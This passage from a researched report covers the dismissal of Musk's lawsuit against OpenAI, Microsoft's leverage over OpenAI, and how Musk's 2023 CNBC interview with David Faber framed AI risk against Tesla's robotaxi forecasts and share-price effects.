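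In January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. A judge may decide a case without a trial only if the two sides do not genuinely dispute any important fact. Here they disputed whether Musk had set conditions, whether he had relied on the 2017 assurances, and when he had found out what OpenAI was doing. Her ruling meant that a jury could reasonably side with Musk, not that he was right.

By the end of the trial, Musk's two remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He wanted Altman's removal, a reversal of the restructuring, and as much as $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm.

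The jury never got that far because of the statute of limitations. According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, starting when he knew of the wrong or should have known of it with reasonable diligence. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives the cut-off dates on the verdict form as August 2021 for OpenAI, three years before the lawsuit, and November 2021 for Microsoft. Musk was too late if he had learned of the alleged breach before the cut-off.

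Musk's statements to Faber could not by themselves have made his lawsuit late. He filed the federal case less than 15 months after the interview. If he had first discovered the change on the day of the broadcast, he could have sued for unjust enrichment until May 2025 and for breach of trust until May 2026. The interview proves that he knew of the change by May 2023, but OpenAI's defense required that he knew, or had good reason to know, almost two years earlier.

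Altman sent Musk a draft of the for-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not respond to either, but after the press reported on the new company, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He made much the same complaint when he sued in federal court nearly four years later.

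Musk had an answer to each of these. He testified that he saw no reason to sue in 2019 because investors' returns were capped, and that in 2020 Altman reassured him OpenAI would stay a non-profit. He said he realised the truth only in 2022, when he learned that Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion, because he thought it was unlikely to invest that much without expecting a large return. His lawyers argued that the breach was complete only when that investment removed the caps in 2023.

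On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

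Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". Daily Journal reported that Savitt insisted to reporters it was a substantive decision. Savitt has a point, because the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he should have known, which was central to his story of deception. But nobody decided whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one, so the court never answered Musk's question to Faber about whether what OpenAI did was legal.

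Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. His prospects look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when he should have known is a question of fact. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to prove the breach.

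### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

Musk's last claim was that Microsoft might be in charge if OpenAI built "almost godlike intelligence", because Microsoft's rights to the software and model weights would let it cut OpenAI off at any point.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, strongly denied this the same day, according to the report on NECN. He told CNBC that Microsoft had a non-controlling interest and that OpenAI's non-profit board was in control.

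They were talking about different things. Nadella meant the legal right to make OpenAI's decisions, which Microsoft did not have. Musk meant the power that comes from being hard to do without, and there Microsoft's position had grown stronger with each investment, as Gonzalez Rogers sets out:

- July 2019: For $1 billion, Microsoft obtained rights to up to $20 billion of the profits. It became the only supplier of cloud computing to OpenAI and could sell one of its models exclusively for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.
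- March 2021: It invested another $2 billion, with rights to redeem up to $12 billion, and gained broader rights to sell what OpenAI developed.
- January 2023: It agreed to invest $10 billion, with rights to redeem up to $60 billion at first and more from 2025. Its rights to the technology expanded again.

Some people at Microsoft had seen the relationship much as Musk did. Notes from an executives' meeting in October 2020, a few weeks after he complained on Twitter, include the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI. Nadella said at the meeting that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

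Events six months after the interview gave some support to both views. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and gave Microsoft almost no warning. Microsoft could not stop the dismissal, as a company in control of OpenAI could have. But within three days Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory at Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to follow them. Nadella also made a claim very close to what Musk had told Faber. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that his customers need not worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and all the rights it needed to carry on.

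Altman was back within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats. Microsoft helped bring this about, but so did the staff, who wanted Altman back and many of whom stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the computers and the rights to let them continue their work. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, it could not make the decision last. Musk's claim that Microsoft could cut OpenAI off "at any point" probably goes too far, since Microsoft had contracts to honour and billions of dollars staked on OpenAI's success.

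Nadella testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment to Musk. This helped Microsoft's defence but has little to do with how much power Microsoft had. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a trust, because the claim against Microsoft also failed for being filed too late.

The restructuring of October 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of the new public benefit corporation and the non-profit about 26%. By 2026 their shares had fallen to roughly 23% and 22%. The non-profit still appoints the directors, so Nadella's description of who is legally in control remains correct. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions and then let the restructuring go ahead. Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if OpenAI achieves AGI before then.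 But it is no longer OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and OpenAI also rents computing power from competitors such as Oracle and Amazon. If the two companies fell out, Microsoft could still keep using OpenAI's technology, but it would find it much harder to shut OpenAI down than in 2023.

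## How CNBC and the business press presented the danger of AI

Framing is how a report's choice of questions, order and emphasis shapes what an audience thinks a subject is about. In a live interview, the host does much of the framing. Faber's questions determined how long Musk talked about each subject, which can be measured from the transcript.

### How much of the hour went to AI

This table lists the subjects in CNBC's transcript in the order they came up. The word counts exclude the speakers' names. The two largest figures and the total of about 9,900 words are estimates from the length of the text, and the other figures are rounded counts. Goodbyes and requests for more time make up the remainder.

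| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, the economy and China | 3,800 | 38% |
| Musk's time, running Twitter, remote work, free speech, the 2020 election | 2,800 | 28% |
| Musk's own tweets | 800 | 8% |
| AI and fake accounts on Twitter | 370 | 4% |
| Payments on Twitter | 260 | 3% |
| Whether AI will destroy humanity | 160 | 1.6% |
| The pause letter | 90 | 0.9% |
| xAI | 65 | 0.7% |
| Tesla's AI and Waymo | 380 | 4% |
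| OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | 740 | 7% |
| Careers for their children | 300 | 3% |

Extinction and the pause together got 250 words, or 2.5% of the interview, which is about a minute and a half of an hour. Everything from the extinction question to the end makes up a little under a fifth of the interview. If danger also includes the fake accounts and the careers question, where Musk worried about a life without purpose, the total rises to about 920 words, or 9%. Some of the talk about OpenAI also concerned safety, but Musk's tweets still got five times as many words as human extinction.

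Faber mentioned the great productivity gains that many people expected from AI, then Tesla's robots and what AI might enable them to do, and in the same sentence asked Musk for the percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity. After Musk answered, Faber remarked that Musk had called for a pause. When Musk said he had known it would be futile, Faber replied, according to the transcript, "It is futile", which may have been a question.

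Musk had just recommended a pause when Faber said, "But you're starting X.AI". Faber then asked an investor's question, what would set the company apart from its competitors, and did not press Musk on starting an AI company while recommending a pause. Musk soon turned to praising Tesla's AI.

### Faber's follow-up questions

Faber was much more persistent about Musk's tweets than about the danger of AI. That day Musk had compared the investor George Soros to the X-Men villain Magneto and had written that Soros hated humanity. Faber asked four times in a single turn why Musk would share such an opinion when Tesla's customers and Twitter's advertisers might disagree. He also asked whether Musk enjoyed being a target for criticism and whether the tweets hurt the company. He then brought up a tweet about a mass shooting in Texas and disputed Musk's evidence.

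Faber also pressed Musk on self-driving cars. When Musk suggested that full autonomy was close, Faber reminded him that he had said the same in about 2019 and 2020. Musk objected that he had only said "I think". Faber read the qualifiers back to him and asked when it would happen. Musk said it looked like it would happen that year, and Faber asked why.

Faber asked Musk for the percentage chance of extinction, and Musk said only that it was "not zero". Faber did not ask again, and he never asked how AI might kill people or what would prevent it.

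In Faber's defence, he was short of time because Tesla's directors were waiting for Musk. CNBC had also advertised the interview as following Tesla's annual meeting, so viewers had good reason to expect a discussion of Tesla and would have been disappointed if he had spent half the hour on extinction.

But a question like "How would that happen?" takes a few seconds, and Faber and Musk discussed Tesla's AI and Waymo at greater length than extinction and the pause combined. Faber may have left the question out because of his preparation more than a lack of time. He had Musk's old promises about self-driving ready to quote against him, but nothing comparable on AI risk.

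### Tesla's "ChatGPT moment"

When Musk forecast a "ChatGPT moment" for Tesla by the end of 2024, Faber asked him to repeat it. Musk said that 3 million cars would suddenly be able to drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, then 5 million, then 10 million. He gave these numbers and the deadline a few minutes after discussing the risk of extinction without giving a figure.

A great deal of money depended on this forecast. Musk had said earlier that people use a car for perhaps 10 hours a week, while a self-driving taxi might be in use for 50. It would be about five times as useful but cost the same to build. Tesla could then sell cars at no profit and earn its money from the fares.

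The deadline passed without a driverless service. Tesla began a trial in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without a monitor to the public in January 2026 (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). Musk had planned to have 500 cars in service by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running without supervision in June 2026. That August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous.

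The fleet has grown quickly since then. By 2 December 2026 it had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to figures from the website Robotaxi Tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is about one for every 2,300 cars Musk forecast, almost two years after his deadline. They are also Tesla's own taxis, whereas Musk had meant that a software update would turn customers' cars into taxis. The driving software for Tesla's ordinary passenger cars still has "Supervised" in its name.

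Musk also dismissed Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He told Faber that its cars worked only in a small area with very precisely mapped streets, and stopped working whenever they encountered an accident, a parade or road construction. He said Tesla basically had a solution that worked anywhere and was "far more advanced than Google".

Yet Waymo had been carrying passengers with no driver since 2020. Across the country, its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver from April to June 2026, about seven times the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in its best week by late October (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). When Musk announced that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", he was comparing Tesla's best week in Austin, 438,000 miles in October, with Waymo's spring average there of 406,000.

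Musk was right that Waymo relies on detailed maps, and Tesla's cheaper cars may still win. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla announced the same total about a year and a half after its trial began, though Kothari notes that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Musk told Faber that Tesla was already ahead in 2023 and would have millions of driverless cars by the end of 2024, and Tesla's recent growth does not make those claims correct.

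### The headlines and the share price

The headline of CNBC's own write-up mentioned Tesla, Twitter and Musk's tweets. Rosoff and Kolodny's list of topics began with his takeover of Twitter, including the $40 million in advertising he said it had lost after users attached corrections to two companies' ads. The title of the accompanying video came from Musk's reply, when asked about his tweets, that he would say what he wanted even if it cost him money.

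Fortune's *Has Elon Musk become a risk to his own investors?* (Hetzner, 2023) covered the same reply and described Faber wincing at it. A second Fortune article (2023) was about AI but dealt with Musk's regrets over OpenAI and his lost friendship with Larry Page. Three days later, Fortune reported the anger in Taiwan at his remark that there was a "certain inevitability" about China absorbing the island. InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?*, an article for small investors, was an exception. It picked out three quotations on AI and called his view practical.

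Editors had a reasonable excuse for passing over the risk of extinction, because Musk had been warning about AI for years and another warning was hardly news. His refusal to moderate his tweets, however, could immediately affect Tesla's sales and Twitter's advertising.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the AI remarks, 160 words about extinction, on Tesla's share price. The interview aired after the stock market had closed, so investors could respond in ordinary trading only the next day. By then they had also heard that Tesla would try advertising, that Musk was staying as chief executive and that he expected a difficult year for the economy.

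Researchers have measured what CNBC interviews do to share prices on average. Finance researchers Young Han Kim and Felix Meschke studied 6,937 interviews with chief executives, broadcast between June 1997 and December 2006. They used a method called an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the event and subtracts this from how it did move. In the version that Meschke (2001), in *CEO Interviews on CNBC*, sets out, the calculation is

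abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where past prices supply α, the share's usual drift, and β, its sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.5%, so if it rises by 4% the abnormal return is 2.5%.

Kim and Meschke also adjusted for company size and other factors. According to LeCompte, in *Stock Spikes Around CEO Interviews*, shares gained an abnormal 1.62% from two trading days before the interview to the day itself, then lost 1.08%, about two-thirds of the gain, over the next ten trading days. The buyers were mainly individual investors, and Gray (2013), in *CEO Interviews on CNBC*, adds that short sellers, who profit when a price falls, were unusually active on the day of the interview.

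Meschke argued that such interviews contain little new information, because they usually follow an announcement and chief executives own shares and want to sound optimistic. The temporary rise suggests that attention alone can move a share price. Musk's forecast of millions of driverless cars fits this description of an optimistic executive well, but his warning about extinction does not, since it gave nobody a reason to buy Tesla shares.

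The study is a poor guide to what happened to Tesla in 2023. The effect was already weaker in the second half of the sample, and smaller for executives who had often been on CNBC. The study also averaged over thousands of interviews, which largely cancelled out unrelated news, and this is impossible with a single interview.

### How other journalists have covered AI risk

Like business television, other news media pay more attention to AI's economic effects than to extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms each mentioned. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one harm. About 25.3% of these mentioned economic risks such as lost jobs, while 7.24% mentioned existential risks,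 a category that included loss of control.

These percentages are approximate. In a check against 1,060 harms labelled by people, GPT-4o put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages also kept most of the articles out of the sample, which probably excluded much of the business press. But errors of this size would not easily explain a gap of more than three to one. Since more than nine in ten articles about AI's harms did not mention existential risk, Faber was unusual in raising it.

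Musk's answer is of a type that *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) calls "boon and bane", in which AI brings either a golden age or an apocalypse. Coders for the study read 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in four countries, including the Wall Street Journal, published in the two years before ChatGPT's release. The most common frame, at 35.5%, was progress, meaning AI's practical uses and concrete dangers. Economic consequences accounted for 13.1%, and ethics was the rarest of the six frames. Business people and politicians were the most euphoric speakers.

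*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found that their coverage of AI was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own AI. In a one-to-one interview, only the host can offer another view. Faber asked Musk why people were not talking about Tesla's AI, and did not challenge the claim that it was ahead of Waymo.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found that the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo repeatedly presented AI as inevitable between June 2020 and September 2023. Musk and Faber did much the same when they agreed, or seemed to agree, that a pause was futile. Neither mentioned that governments could impose one, as the letter had proposed.

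Tucker Carlson had gotten more out of Musk about regulation on Fox News a month earlier. But Carlson did not have a shareholder meeting to cover, so the difference may be due to the occasion as much as to the channel.

Musk Wiki's *CNBC / David Faber (2025)* records that Faber interviewed Musk at the Austin factory again on 20 May 2025, in two segments. The description of CNBC's *Elon Musk Weighs In… And Fed Survey Results* (2025) lists the planned launch of Tesla's robotaxis, Musk's time as chief executive, and DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort he had led. It does not mention the danger of AI, although Musk had discussed that danger with Senator Cruz two months earlier. The description is short, so Faber may still have raised the subject.

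Two interviews with the same guest and host, both at a Tesla factory, are too few to show how business television treats AI risk. Broadcast captions could provide a proper sample. *Selling anger* (2025), a University of Colorado Boulder study, used captions from six networks, including CNBC, Bloomberg TV and Fox Business, to track which public figures the channels mentioned between 2012 and 2024. Searching captions for "extinction" in a similar way, then reading the questions hosts asked next, would show whether Faber's single question was typical.
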